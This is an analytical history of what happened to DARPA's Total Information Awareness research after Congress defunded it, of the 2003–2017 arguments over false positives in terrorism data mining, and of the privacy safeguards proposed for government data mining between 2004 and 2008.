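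*Newsweek* had already named Topsail on 8 February, in a report by Michael Hirsh quoted by SourceWatch. The report cited two unnamed officials who said that "the core of TIA" survived as Topsail. According to Harris, the core was Basketball, and Topsail was a companion project. The Air Force laboratory that administered Topsail's contracts told Harris that it was cancelling the project for lack of funds.

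ARDA also kept the experimental network on which agencies had tested TIA's tools. Government Executive reported in June 2006 that ARDA took over the network in late 2003 and renamed it the Research Development and Experimental Collaboration. ARDA continued Poindexter's custom of naming each round of experiments after a wind. In August 2003, agencies connected to the network through a total of 23 computers, called nodes. Official documents showed that the NSA alone had at least 15 by December 2004, and a former official thought the number had since grown considerably.

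None of this evidence, including Harris's documents, shows that the NSA used TIA's tools to eavesdrop on Americans. Harris told Democracy Now! that the question remained open. Popp, Poindexter's former deputy, said that the NSA had not used the tools for domestic surveillance as part of his research, but that he could not speak for what it had done separately. Popp later said it was plausible that the eavesdropping program could use the same sorts of tools. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny anything.

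Tangram, a new program with the same aim as TIA, appeared in the autumn of 2006. *Total Information Lives Again* (Waterman, 2006) described it as a system that Negroponte's office was developing to search records of everyday events for patterns that looked like terrorist planning. The government had awarded three contracts, worth nearly $12 million in total, to two firms that had worked on TIA and one that had worked on Genoa. The shared contractors suggest that the intelligence agencies were still interested in pattern-based search, but they do not make Tangram a continuation of TIA, since few firms did this kind of work.

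Later accounts added little independent evidence about the transfers. The National Research Council stated in 2008 that much of TIA's research had moved to an office serving the NSA, but its source was Harris's article. Harris told the story again in his 2010 book *The Watchers*. The public record of what happened to Basketball and Topsail therefore depends largely on one reporter's work, part of which consists of documents.

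### What happened to the privacy research

ARDA discarded some parts of TIA. In February 2006 Harris wrote only that it "may have" dropped or reduced the privacy protections in the prototype. By June Government Executive reported that ARDA had discontinued the multimillion-dollar effort to build privacy technology and abandoned the audit trails that would have permanently recorded any abuse by users. Harris went further when discussing his book in WNYC Studios' *The Watchers*, saying that privacy was the only piece of TIA that the NSA threw away. That is probably an overstatement, because Government Executive listed the privacy work as the most notable of several programs that ARDA ended.

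The National Research Council confirmed that the Palo Alto Research Center stopped work on the privacy appliance when Congress ended TIA's funding. No prototype had become public by 2008, and the council thought it unlikely that one would soon. Selective revelation was still promised for other government data-mining systems, but they had no research program to develop it.

Congress and ARDA share responsibility for the end of the privacy work. Congress banned spending on every component that DARPA had developed, including those meant to restrain the others, and made an exception for tools for "processing, analysis, and collaboration". It could have adopted the House's bill, which would have let the privacy research continue. But even under the exception, an agency that wanted to protect privacy could surely have argued that an audit log was part of an analysis tool. ARDA inherited a prototype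 that included privacy technology and chose not to continue developing that technology.

ARDA gave no public explanation. It may have reasoned that the law now confined the tools to foreign intelligence, so it no longer needed software to hide the identities of innocent Americans. That would be a fair argument for dropping selective revelation, provided that no information about Americans reached the network, but it would not justify giving up the audit trails. A law limiting whom analysts may search is hard to enforce without a record of whom they searched, and such records were especially valuable in a classified program that outsiders could not inspect.

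At least one observer, Peter Harsha of the Computing Research Association, which represents academic computer scientists, had predicted this outcome. In *Total Information Awareness* (2006), a message to a mailing list, he recalled writing in April 2004 of his frustration that the rush to kill TIA would also kill its privacy and security research and push the more worrying parts of the program further out of sight.

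### Did the defunding fail?

The National Research Council concluded in 2008 that the immediate result of Congress's action was to move the Pentagon's data mining out of public view and free it from the legal restrictions that had applied to it. The action also blocked money for privacy research and weakened the public debate, the council found. It quoted Taipale, who wrote soon after the vote that the end of TIA was likely to prove a "pyrrhic victory" for civil liberties. In his view, Congress could have set rules for the technology and insisted on privacy features if the research had stayed in a public project, but similar projects were now spread through agencies where they were hard to review.

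The record supports most of the council's account. TIA had published its plans and budget and had reported to Congress in public. Its successors had code names, and in 2006 Wyden could not get a public answer about whether they existed. The council was less accurate about the legal restrictions. Congress gave up its right to approve each use of the tools in advance, but section 8131 still barred agencies from using them on American citizens inside the United States.

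The documented transfers covered only part of TIA, namely a prototype, a network and software that helped analysts work together. The search of ordinary people's transactions had only ever run on data about imaginary people, and Harris's article did not report that ARDA had taken it over or had begun to search commercial records. The contracts he documented for the prototype and for Topsail came to less than $23 million over several years, under a seventh of what DARPA had requested for the office's programs in fiscal 2004 alone. Classified budgets may have held much more, so these figures are a minimum.

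There is a good case that Congress voted for the transfers. The negotiators stated openly that their agreement did not restrict the intelligence agencies from using such tools, and the act itself authorised and funded the program. Schneier (2006), in *NSA Warrantless Wiretapping and Total Information Awareness*, quoted a *Technology Review* article in which people who had seen the classified annex said it preserved money for TIA's components. If so, some members of Congress knew what they were keeping. On this view, nobody defied the ban, because Congress objected to a system that might search Americans' private records, stopped it, and kept the tools for use against foreign terrorists.

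That defence holds for Basketball and Topsail only if they belonged to the program described in the annex, because the ban otherwise covered successor programs and individual components wherever they went. Harris's reporting gives no reason to think that the two projects fell outside that program, but outsiders cannot check this. Renaming the projects did not make the transfers illegal, but it made it harder for anyone without access to the annex to notice that the work had continued. Harris concluded that the new names were apparently meant to hide the projects' identities.

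The House's bill would have avoided some of these losses, though fewer than critics of the defunding tend to suggest. Research and the work on privacy would have continued in the open, and Congress would have had to vote before any agency used the tools on Americans at home. But the bill exempted foreign intelligence, so the NSA could still have adopted the tools for that purpose without a vote. The clearer loss was of knowledge, because Congress closed the office running the experiment with simulated transactions, which might have shown in public that such searches did not work.

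No version of the bill would have affected the NSA's warrantless surveillance, which Bush had authorised on 4 October 2001, eleven days before Poindexter presented his plan to DARPA. By the middle of 2002, according to Government Executive, the NSA was secretly collecting huge amounts of telephone and internet data. Congress spent most of 2003 debating whether the Pentagon should be allowed to develop software for searching Americans' records, while the NSA, itself part of the Pentagon, was already collecting them. The public did not learn of Bush's order for two more years.

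## The dispute over false positives in terrorism data mining, 2003–2017

Specialists disagreed about whether pattern-based search could find terrorists before Congress closed TIA. In May 2003, a few days after DARPA's report to Congress, *New Poll* (Piatetsky-Shapiro, 2003) asked readers of a data miners' newsletter whether they believed DARPA, which expected to find likely terrorists while keeping false positives manageable, or its critics, who expected the system to fail. For the next fourteen years, people argued about this using arithmetic, comparisons from business and computer simulations, because hardly anyone outside the intelligence agencies could test a real system.

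### A trillion events and ten plots

Bruce Schneier, a computer security specialist, published the best-known calculation in *Why Data Mining Won't Stop Terror*, a *Wired* essay. (The copy on his website is dated March 2005 but cites press reports from early 2006.) He imagined a system that checks about ten events a day, such as emails, phone calls, purchases and web visits, for each person in the United States. That comes to roughly a trillion events a year, and he supposed that ten of them belonged to real terrorist plots. He assumed a detection rate of 99.9% and a false-positive rate of 1%, which he considered unrealistically good.

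Such a system would probably find all ten plots. But it would also raise 10 billion false alarms a year (1% of a trillion), or a billion for every real plot. The police would have to work through about 27 million false alarms a day to find one plot roughly every five weeks.

Schneier then lowered the assumed false-positive rate to one in a million, a figure he called absurd. The system would still raise a million false alarms a year, or about 2,700 a day and 100,000 for each plot. With a threshold that strict, it would also miss some of the ten plots.

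These numbers are so large partly because Schneier counted events rather than people. Ten billion alarms among 300 million people is about 33 a year for every American, and no agency would open a new investigation each time. If a farmer's weekly fertiliser order set off an alarm, an investigator who had cleared him once could ignore the later ones. Schneier also assumed each plot would produce only one event. A real plot would produce many, and the system would need to detect only some of them.

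Jensen, Rattigan and Blau (2003), in *Information Awareness*, had found a similar problem in a letter to Congress about TIA from the policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists. The letter warned that a system with an error rate of 0.1%, run on everyone each month, could wrongly identify 3 million citizens a year. The committee assumed that the system would flag different people every month. If it flagged the same people each time, the number would be about 300,000.

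*Terrorists, Data Mining, and the Base Rate Fallacy*, a post on Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, quoted a calculation that counted people instead of events. It assumed 1,000 terrorists among 300 million residents and a detection rate of 40%. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the system would flag 3 million innocent people, or 7,500 for each terrorist it caught. At a rate of one in a million, it would flag 300 innocent people and 400 terrorists. In both cases, the ratio of false alarms to real cases is about 130,000 times lower than in Schneier's own calculation, which counted events.

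The second result is not a forecast, because nobody knows how to judge a person's whole life with an error rate of one in a million. At an error rate of 1%, the system is unworkable whichever way one counts. Schneier's argument is therefore sound for the kind of system he described, but his ratio of a billion to one is not a reliable guide to how many people it would wrongly accuse.

### Why banks can do it

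Schneier accepted that data mining works for some problems, and his example was credit-card fraud. He reported that the United States had 900 million cards and that thieves stole and used about 1% of them each year. At that base rate, if a system had the same error rates as his first terrorism detector, half the cards it flagged would be stolen.

The comparison slightly favors the banks because they check individual transactions, and the owner makes most of those even on a card that a thief eventually steals. Their base rate is therefore below 1%, but still far higher than ten in a trillion.

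Banks have other advantages. Many card thieves behave alike, buying expensive goods that are easy to resell. A false alarm leads only to a phone call, and the bank learns from the customer's answer whether the system was right. A bank can also tolerate missing some thefts. As Senator observed, a fraud department tries to minimise its total losses over many cases, while a counterterrorism agency wants to prevent every attack.

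### Too few attacks to learn from

Jonas and Harper also used the base-rate argument, but first they argued that there were too few terrorist attacks to build a model from. Companies build their fraud models from many thousands of known cases a year. Terrorists carried out only one or two major attacks every few years and planned each one differently, so there was no stable pattern for a computer to learn. Better software would not make up for the lack of examples.

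Jonas and Harper supported the argument with a comparison from marketing. A retailer opening a new store might study its thousand best customers, buy data on their incomes, children and magazine subscriptions, and send advertisements to similar households nearby. Marketers have millions of examples to learn from, yet only a few percent of the households they target respond. A wasted advertisement costs about a dollar, but a mistaken terrorism investigation takes up agents' time and may harm an innocent person. Jonas and Harper concluded that a government with far fewer examples could not expect to do better than marketers.

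Jonas and Harper thought that searching for anything unusual might be worse than picking people at random, since terrorists could avoid notice by behaving as normally as possible.

They also described how Hank Asher, owner of the data company Seisint, tried to find terrorists by profile after the September 11 attacks. He searched the company's records for people in America with characteristics he thought might point to terrorism, including ethnicity and religion. His first search returned 32,000 people. He eventually produced a list of the 1,200 he considered most dangerous, which included five of the 19 hijackers.

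Five of the 1,200 people on Asher's list were hijackers, or one in 240, compared with about one in 16 million in the whole population. An agency that had received such a list in August 2001 would have been foolish to ignore it, even though more than 99% of it was wrong, as Jonas and Harper emphasised. Their stronger objection was that Asher made the list after the attack, when everyone knew who the hijackers were and how they had operated. It is easy to design a profile that fits people already identified, so the case provides no evidence that the method could have found the hijackers beforehand.

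The shortage of examples also makes a system hard to test. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* described an NSA project called Skynet, which looked for terrorists among mobile phone users but had only seven known terrorists as examples. The NSA gave the software the records of six of them and of 100,000 randomly chosen users, then tested whether it could find the seventh. Patrick Ball, a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, objected that there were too few known terrorists to train and test the model, and that any assessment would be worthless if the NSA had used the same records for both. Even if the software found each of the seven in turn, its true detection rate could still plausibly be as low as 65%.

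Jonas and Harper proposed subject-based search instead, and argued that it would have been enough in 2001. The CIA learned in March 2000 that Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles after the al-Qaeda meeting in Malaysia, but it did not tell the FBI. Khalid al-Mihdhar, another future hijacker, was on the same flight. Both men got California driving licences in their real names, and the San Diego telephone directory listed al-Hazmi's address. When the FBI began looking for al-Mihdhar in late August 2001, it treated the lead as routine and assigned it to one agent, who had never worked on a counterterrorism lead, and gave him 30 days to open a case. Jonas and Harper wrote that a private investigator with access to commercial records might have found both men easily.

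Even allowing for hindsight, this is better evidence than Asher's list, because the government had the names of two plotters before the attack and did not need to know how the plot would end. But it is only one case, and a favourable one, since the agencies already suspected them.

### The defenders reply

In January 2007, a month after Jonas and Harper published their critique, Taipale answered it before the Senate Judiciary Committee. He began with a marketing example in which 2.5% of all households would respond to an advertisement but 5% of targeted households do. Jonas and Harper would count the other 95% as mistakes, but the retailer has doubled its response rate and halved the cost of finding each customer. Data miners call this improvement over the general population "lift", and Taipale argued that any appreciable lift would help an agency decide where to use its limited staff.

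He was right that a low response rate does not mean the targeting failed, but the size of the lift matters a lot when terrorists are so rare. Doubling a base rate of one in 100,000 gives one in 50,000, which is still too low to justify investigating anyone. A search needs a lift in the thousands to be useful against terrorism.

Taipale responded to the shortage of examples by arguing that a computer need not learn what a whole attack looks like. Terrorists also commit identity theft, move money, set up front businesses, acquire weapons and watch their targets, and many of these activities are common enough to study. Separate models could each look for one activity, and the system could combine their results. Analysts could fill the remaining gaps by imagining plots based on past attacks and advice published on jihadist websites.

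Looking for component activities, such as identity theft, is a reasonable answer to the problem of learning patterns, but it makes the base-rate problem more important. Examples of identity theft are plentiful because many ordinary criminals commit it, and nearly all of them have no connection to terrorism. Senator, who made the same argument in 2009, acknowledged that people mostly carry out the component activities for legitimate reasons. The method works only if the combination of activities is much rarer among innocent people than any single activity.

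Terrorists might also learn how to avoid the system. Two students, Samidh Chakrabarti and Aaron Strauss, had described a way to defeat the software that selected airline passengers for extra screening. In their example, airports gave extra screening to 8% of passengers, a quarter of them chosen at random. A terrorist group could send its recruits on repeated harmless flights, then assign the attack to someone the software had never selected. Senator considered this a serious criticism but replied that the group would need several recruits for each role and that every trial flight would give one of them a chance to make a mistake. Taipale made a similar point about roadblocks. British forces looking for IRA members also watched the side roads, because a driver who turned off to avoid a checkpoint gave himself away.

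Those replies depend on someone watching the routes people take to avoid screening. In the students' example, when a recruit passed unnoticed, the group learned that he was safe to use, but the software gained no information.

Taipale accepted the critics' arithmetic for a single test. In his example, a 99.9% accurate test applied to 300 million people, 3,000 of them terrorists, would flag 2,997 terrorists and about 300,000 innocent people, roughly 100 for each terrorist. He objected mainly that no competent agency would build a system with only one test. It would start with a group of people at higher risk, run a test that required few resources, and then run a more resource-intensive one on the people the first test flagged. Investigators would then look for people connected with the terrorists they had found, which would lead them to some terrorists the tests had missed.

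Taipale relied for this argument on the 2003 simulation by Jensen and colleagues and on Senator's 2005 paper, *Multi-Stage Classification*. Senator had analysed how to arrange a series of increasingly accurate and expensive tests so that an agency collects more data on a person only as suspicion grows.

### How several tests can beat one

The benefit is easiest to calculate with odds, the number of real cases for each innocent one. Suppose a population contains T terrorists and I innocent people, so the odds are T/I. A first test with detection rate d₁ and false-positive rate f₁ marks d₁T terrorists and f₁I innocent people. The odds on its list are therefore

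(T/I) × (d₁/f₁)

This is the precision formula for a single test, written as odds. Now suppose that a second test examines everyone on the list. If its errors are independent of the first test's, it marks the fraction d₂ of the remaining terrorists and the fraction f₂ of the remaining innocent people, just as it would in any other group. The same reasoning applies to every further test, so

odds after screening = odds before screening × (d₁/f₁) × (d₂/f₂) × …

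Each positive result multiplies the odds that a case is real by the ratio of the test's detection rate to its false-positive rate. The detection rates multiply too, so each added test misses some of the real cases that reached it.

In Taipale's population, the starting odds are about 1 to 100,000. Suppose the first test has a detection rate of 99% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and the second 99.9% and 0.1%. The first multiplies the odds by 99 and the second by 999, or almost 99,000 together, so the final odds are about even. The first test flags 2,970 terrorists and 3 million innocent people. The second, applied to that group, flags 2,967 terrorists and 3,000 innocent people. About half the people on the final list are innocent, compared with 99% if the second test were used alone, and the two tests together miss only 33 terrorists.

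Senator's 2009 paper applies the same pair of tests to a high-risk group that makes up 5% of the population and whose members are ten times more likely to be terrorists. If that means ten times the rate in the whole population, the group has 15 million members, of whom 1,500 are terrorists. The two tests would leave about 1,480 terrorists and 150 innocent people, a precision of about 91%.

But the other 1,500 terrorists are outside the high-risk group and are never tested. Senator's remedy is to follow the connections of the terrorists whom the tests find. In a cell of five people, each with an even chance of being in the high-risk group, the tests have about a 97% chance of finding at least one member, who may lead investigators to the others. This is why Senator claimed only that the system would detect almost all terrorist groups "of reasonable size". A terrorist acting alone would have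 an even chance of being outside the high-risk group and so never being tested.

### When the tests make the same mistakes

All these results assume that the tests make independent errors, meaning that an innocent person flagged by the first test is no more likely than any other innocent person to be flagged by the second. But people who look suspicious in one set of records often look suspicious in another. A chemistry student from abroad may buy laboratory supplies, send money overseas and book one-way flights. Three tests that each check for one of these behaviors would all flag the student, even though all three behaviors come from studying chemistry abroad.

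In the example, the second test used alone would wrongly flag 300,000 people. If its errors are independent, the first test would have flagged only 1% of those people, and would clear the other 99% before the second test saw them. The more the two tests agree in their mistakes, the fewer people the first one clears:

| Share of the second test's mistakes that the first also makes | Innocent people left | Precision | Effect of the first test on the odds |
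|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 3,000 | 50% | × 99 |
| 10% | 30,000 | 9% | × 10 |
| 50% | 150,000 | 2% | × 2 |
| 100% | 300,000 | 1% | none |

Each test has the same error rate in every row, but the overlap between the people they wrongly flag changes. If the first test also wrongly flags one in ten of the people the second test wrongly flags, the system has already lost nine-tenths of the benefit of adding the first test. If the mistakes overlap completely, the first test saves effort but does not improve the final list.

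An agency therefore cannot calculate the accuracy of a staged system from the accuracy of its individual tests. It has to measure how later tests perform on the people whom earlier tests have flagged. Senator recommended combining techniques with "uncorrelated errors", but his example assumed that the two tests were independent, so it shows what such a system could achieve but not whether anyone could build one.

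Human review does not automatically solve the problem of false positives. *Twenty-First Century Wiretapping*, a blog post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, discussed software that would scan intercepted messages and pass suspicious ones to analysts. One reader commented that analysts who believed the software was accurate would manage to find evidence that it was right. If so, their review would add little to the software's screening and would make the measured false-positive rate lower than the true rate.

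### The simulation with linked suspects

Jensen and colleagues studied a different way to improve a first test, using the connections between people. They simulated 5,000 people in 1,000 groups of five and made about 2% of the groups terrorist cells. They gave each person a random suspicion score that was higher on average for terrorists. In their main example, a randomly chosen terrorist would outscore a randomly chosen innocent person about 86% of the time. Each person also had four links to others, such as phone calls or shared addresses, about half of them within the person's own group.

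The program had data on the links between people but not on who belonged to which group. In a second pass, it replaced each person's score with the average of that score and the scores of everyone linked to them. This usually lowered the score of an innocent person who had scored unusually high, because their neighbours had low scores, and raised the score of a terrorist who had scored low, because their accomplices had higher ones. At every threshold, the second pass caught more terrorists than the first for the same rate of false positives.

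The researchers also tested a version that used less personal information. The program collected links only for the 2% of people with the highest initial scores, and then for the people connected to them. This version was less accurate, but it needed complete records on only about 10% of the population, which in the United States would still be 30 million people.

This work, which DARPA partly funded through EELD, refuted the idea that a system must judge every person separately, but it did not show that the number of false positives would be acceptable in practice. In the simulated population, one person in 50 was a terrorist, while the researchers put even extremely high estimates for the United States at less than one in 10,000. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the first pass in their main example would catch about 20% of terrorists, and about 29% of the people on its list would be terrorists.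 If only one person in 10,000 were a terrorist, that share would fall to 0.2%. Even if the second pass caught every terrorist at the same false-positive rate, the share would be only 1%.

Jensen and colleagues also noted that their method would be almost no help against terrorists who had no contact with one another, and that members of a cell could avoid contact or create misleading links. They had assumed that the errors of the first pass were unrelated to who was linked to whom, which they called "almost certainly false" in many cases. Friends and relatives resemble one another, so the first pass may wrongly give high scores to a whole group, such as foreign students who share a flat. Averaging their scores will then make the mistake look more certain.

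### Harper's answer to Taipale

After the Senate hearing, Senator Arlen Specter asked Jim Harper to respond to Taipale's claim about multiple tests. Harper (2007), in *Written Questions for Jim Harper*, called parts of the method "cheating". Its designers started with a high-risk group and used known terrorists to find the ones they had missed, but in a real search they would not know who the terrorists were or which population they were in. Following links from mere suspects instead would make almost everyone a suspect, because a few steps connect nearly everybody.

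The first objection is a fair criticism of Senator's example, which gives no method for choosing the high-risk group. It is weaker against the use he preferred. His 2009 paper contrasted screening all airline passengers, who are no more dangerous than anyone else, with searching lawfully collected intelligence databases. People are in those databases because somebody already had a reason to suspect them, so the higher base rate comes from earlier investigation rather than the designer's guess.

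Harper's second objection doesn't account for the possibility that investigators might confirm, through surveillance or an arrest, that one person on the final list is a terrorist. They could then follow that person's connections as they would in any other case. His warning applies to systems that follow links before anyone has confirmed the suspicion, because if half the people on the list were innocent, half the searches would start from an innocent person.

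Harper also argued that supporters of data mining should have to show it could find terrorists before the government searched the records of law-abiding people, and that Taipale had only tried to refute the arguments against it. Taipale thought nobody should demand perfection from a technology before research had been done on it. It is hard to meet both demands, because proof required tests on real data, and Harper objected to spending public money on sifting through real people's records.

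### How wrong can a useful list be?

The two sides also made different assumptions about what would happen to the people a search flagged. Jonas and Harper assumed a full investigation. At an error rate of 1%, the government would have to investigate 3 million people, which it could not afford, and the work would take agents away from better leads. Taipale would have allowed a match to trigger only further screening, with no automatic penalty. He pointed out that in 1971 a federal court had approved using behavioural profiles to select airline passengers for weapons searches, although only 6% of the people searched on that basis were armed.

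That precedent involved a brief search at an airport, and 6% is far better than any result in the critics' calculations. Harper also objected that further screening does harm, because the government collects more data on everyone who fails the first test. In the example with two tests, that would include 3 million innocent people.

The post from CITP took a middle position. It argued that listening to ten innocent conversations could be justified if the eleventh exposed a serious crime, so critics had to show more than that most flags would be wrong. But the software also needed a threshold at which it caught a useful number of criminals without flagging too many other people. The post suggested that the speech-recognition software of the time probably had no such threshold. It proposed that the government test this by running its software on a large number of real messages, counting the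 flags without keeping the messages, and then running it on messages already known to be criminal.

The first half of this experiment works well because terrorists are rare. Nearly every flag in ordinary traffic will be false, so the share of messages flagged is a very good estimate of the false-positive rate. The second half is again limited by the shortage of examples.

### Where 100,000 to one comes from

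Later writers most readily quoted the figure of 100,000 false positives for every terrorist. It is in the title of Munk's 2017 literature review, *100,000 false positives for every real terrorist*, which concluded that algorithms do not work for detecting terrorism. In a passage that Pohjonen quotes in *‘Terrorism Informatics’ Part IV*, Munk repeated the argument that there is too little data to train a model, and wrote that each attack can be seen as unique. He regarded subject-based search as ordinary police work in digital form, which makes no predictions.

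Munk's abstract says "potentially 100,000" and gives no base rate or error rate. Without those, nobody can tell what kind of system the number describes. Earlier calculations, all for a single test, had produced very different ratios:

| Calculation | What the system checks | Real cases | False-positive rate | False positives per real case found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schneier, first system | 1 trillion events | 10 | 1% | 1 billion |
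| Jeffrey Rosen, cited by Jonas and Harper | 300 million people | 19 | 1% | about 160,000 |
| Schneier, improved system | 1 trillion events | 10 | 0.0001% | 100,000 or more |
| *Scientific American*, quoted by Jensen and colleagues | 280 million people | 1,000 | 1% | about 2,800 |
| Taipale | 300 million people | 3,000 | 0.1% | about 100 |

The Wall Street Journal reported another estimate, about 10,000 to one, which a doctoral student in ecology had calculated on his blog and several news outlets had repeated.

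Munk's ratio matches the one for Schneier's improved system, but Schneier counted plots, and Munk applied the ratio to terrorists. The ratio would also be strange in Taipale's population, which has almost exactly 100,000 innocent people for each terrorist, because a system could reach it there by flagging everybody. With a false-positive rate of 1% and nearly perfect detection, the ratio would be right if the country had about 30 terrorists. That number is plausible for people preparing an attack at a given moment, but not for everyone an agency might call a terrorist.

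The figure is therefore one possible result among many, and Munk's review does not show that it is typical. It spread without these qualifications. For example, ZME Science (2021) reported fears of 100,000 false positives for every detected terrorist in an article about algorithms and counterterrorism in France. Munk's broader doubts have better support than his figure. Verhelst, Stannat and Mecacci (2020), in *Machine Learning Against Terrorism*, also concluded that machine learning on bulk data was unlikely to pinpoint terrorists, partly because attacks differ so much.

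### Which claims survived

The critics were right about the system that had alarmed the public, which would search everyone's ordinary transactions for terrorists nobody yet suspected. Senator's view is the best evidence for this, because he defended data mining and worked for SAIC, whose subsidiary had built TIA's prototype. In 2009 he agreed with Jonas and Harper that predictive data mining was unlikely to be useful as the first step in mass screening. He added that commercial transactions were often neither useful nor appropriate as a source, and that no algorithm could yet discover patterns that predicted terrorism. He called terrorists who act alone the most serious difficulty.

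The critics were wrong to treat the arithmetic of one test as a limit on every possible system. Combining independent tests can raise very low odds that a flagged person is a terrorist to even odds, and links between people contain information that testing each person separately would miss. But the defenders showed this only with invented populations and assumed error rates. Taipale conceded that research on real systems would be needed to find out whether the drawbacks could become acceptable. Neither he nor Senator offered measurements from a working counterterrorism system showing that its later tests made different mistakes from its earlier ones.

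The two sides were closer on what an agency should do. Senator wrote that following connections from known suspects "matters more" than patterns, which was Jonas and Harper's main recommendation. Jonas and Harper made an exception for data already known to contain many real cases. In a March 2006 blog post, which Taipale quoted to the Senate, Jonas had given the example of the hundreds of thousands of people in the United States on expired visas. He thought data mining could be "quite useful" for deciding which of them to investigate first.

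## The safeguards proposed for government data mining, 2004–2008

Between 2004 and 2008, a Pentagon advisory committee, Congress and the National Research Council each set out rules for agencies that wanted to try pattern-based search, before specialists had settled whether it could find terrorists. Most of the rules concern who may approve a search, who checks that it works and what happens to the people it wrongly flags.

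### The Pentagon's advisory committee

Defense Secretary Rumsfeld appointed the Technology and Privacy Advisory Committee in February 2003, during the controversy over TIA. Newton Minow, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, led its eight members, most of them senior lawyers. Rumsfeld asked them for safeguards that would keep TIA and any similar Pentagon technology consistent with the law and American values on privacy.

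The Technology and Privacy Advisory Committee's *Safeguarding Privacy in the Fight Against Terrorism* (2004) called TIA "a flawed effort to achieve worthwhile ends". It blamed DARPA for appearing insensitive to privacy and for describing the program inconsistently. It considered data mining a vital tool against terrorism, but warned that searching the records of people who had done nothing suspicious could become a modern version of the "general search". In colonial America, officials with a general warrant could search any place for anything. The Fourth Amendment ended such searches by requiring a warrant to name the place and the things sought.

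The committee soon decided that rules for TIA alone would achieve little, because other agencies had similar programs. One member, John Marsh, testified in August 2004 that dealing only with TIA would be like putting one finger in a dike that needed many (House Judiciary Committee, *Privacy and Civil Liberties in the Hands of the Government*, 2005). Seven of the committee's 12 recommendations were for the Defense Department and five for the whole government.

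*Digging Deeper into Data Mining* (ASIS International, 2004) reported that an agency head would have to authorise data mining in writing. Under the process Marsh described, the agency would then collect only the information it needed, and software would hide people's names from analysts. If the analysts became interested in a particular American, the agency would go to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret to approve intelligence surveillance inside the United States. Officials could recover hidden names under set guidelines. The system would keep an audit trail, its users would receive training, and Congress would oversee the work. *Pentagon Technology and Privacy Advisory Committee urges data mining framework* (Onley, 2004) reported that the committee also wanted a privacy officer senior enough to influence policy and a panel of outside advisers.

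DARPA had planned to let analysts use TIA's search tools before it added an audit log and a way to hide names. The committee made such protections a condition of using the tools. It also chose a court as the outside authority, which DARPA had not named.

Rumsfeld praised the report as a substantial contribution in *Technology and Privacy Advisory Committee Statement Received* (2004), the Department of Defense's May announcement that it had received the report. Marsh told the House that he could not speak for the department on what it would do about the report.

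### A count of programs and a burden of proof

In May 2004 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported 199 data-mining efforts, running or planned, of which 122 used personal information. Marsh mistakenly told the House that 122 was the total. The GAO's count included efforts to detect fraud and improve public services, so it is a poor measure of how many agencies were searching for terrorists.

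Any such count depends on how data mining is defined. The advisory committee's definition was so broad that it covered an official looking up one American's address in a database, and under it the number of efforts would have been far higher than 199.

At the same hearing, Lee Hamilton and Slade Gorton spoke for the 9/11 Commission. The commission had not studied data mining closely, but it proposed that anyone seeking a new security power that might affect individual rights should have to prove that the power would materially improve security and that someone would supervise its use. The commission also wanted a board inside the executive branch to check that agencies protected civil liberties.

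In August 2007 Congress adopted part of this test. The U.S. Code (2017) requires each of the main security agencies to have a senior officer for privacy and civil liberties. When advising on a power, this officer considers whether the agency has adequate supervision and guidelines, as the commission had proposed. But the law drops the commission's requirement to prove that the power would improve security. Instead, the officer considers whether the agency has balanced its need for the power against privacy, a weaker condition that the agency can meet without showing that the power works.

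### The Data Mining Reporting Act

The same 2007 law contained the Federal Agency Data Mining Reporting Act, which requires every federal agency that uses or develops data mining to report on it to Congress each year. The Act covers a program of searches or other analyses of databases that meets three conditions:

- The program looks for a pattern or anomaly that points to terrorist or criminal activity by anyone.
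- It does not start from a particular person or group, whether by name or through other information associated with them.
- Its purpose is not solely to detect fraud or waste in government programs or to protect government computers.

For each program, the agency must describe the goals, the technology and the sources of data, and explain why it considers a particular pattern suspicious. It must assess how well the program works or is likely to work, and how it affects privacy and civil liberties. It must also list the laws that apply and describe its rules for keeping data accurate and protecting people's rights, including any procedure for redress. The report is public, apart from an annex for classified information, sensitive police information and trade secrets. Only certain committees of Congress may see the annex.

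The requirement to explain the pattern is central to the dispute over false positives, since critics doubted that anyone had a reliable pattern to search for. But the Act does not specifically require a detection rate or a false-positive rate, and it lets the agency assess its own work. The agency also does not have to wait for Congress to approve a program, as it would have under the Wyden amendment.

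The second condition leaves out subject-based searches. One argument for this is that an investigator who starts from a suspect already has a reason to look, but such a search can still reach many innocent people. If a suspect has 100 contacts and each of them has 100 others, a two-step search reaches about 10,000 people, and the Act would not require the agency to report any of it. The Act also covers private organisations only when they search on the government's behalf, so it does not require a report when a company scans its customers' records for its own purposes.

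A National Security Agency (2021) report, released in response to a public records request, shows how little the public may learn. The unclassified part, for fiscal 2017, is short and consists largely of the Act's definition. The agency says there that it uses patterns in a known group's activity to look for unknown members, such as terrorists or foreign intelligence officers. It leaves the details to the annex, which covers at least three activities. For the first two, the agency blacked out the technology, the data sources and the assessment of how well the activities work.

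The readable parts of the annex mostly describe safeguards. For one activity, analysts must record a justification for their searches, and the agency audits the searches and normally keeps data for no more than five years. Readers can learn which protections the agency says it applies, but not whether the searches find anyone or how often they are wrong. The committees that receive the full annex may know more. Other agencies have published more, and the Department of Homeland Security's public reports name and describe its screening programs.

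### The National Research Council's study

The National Research Council began its study in late 2005. William Perry, a former defense secretary, and Charles Vest, the president of the National Academy of Engineering, led a committee of 21 people that included statisticians, computer scientists, privacy lawyers and Seattle's police chief. Fred Cate, a law professor who had served as the Pentagon committee's reporter, was also a member, which may help explain why the two groups' recommendations are so similar. The members heard from people on both sides of the argument about false positives, including Jonas, Jensen and Taipale. They worked from unclassified material and did not evaluate any particular program.

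The National Research Council's best-known conclusion was that automated identification of terrorists is "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal" for developers. The council meant using a computer to search large databases for any unusual pattern that might indicate a plot. This was not feasible because investigators would run out of time and staff before they had checked the false leads. It was undesirable partly because such a search inevitably invades innocent people's privacy.

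The council applied this conclusion to data mining "or any other known methodology", so its judgement about feasibility depends on the techniques known in 2008. A better technique could overturn that judgement, but would do less to answer the privacy objection. The council said that examining identifiable records while preserving privacy was a contradiction in terms.

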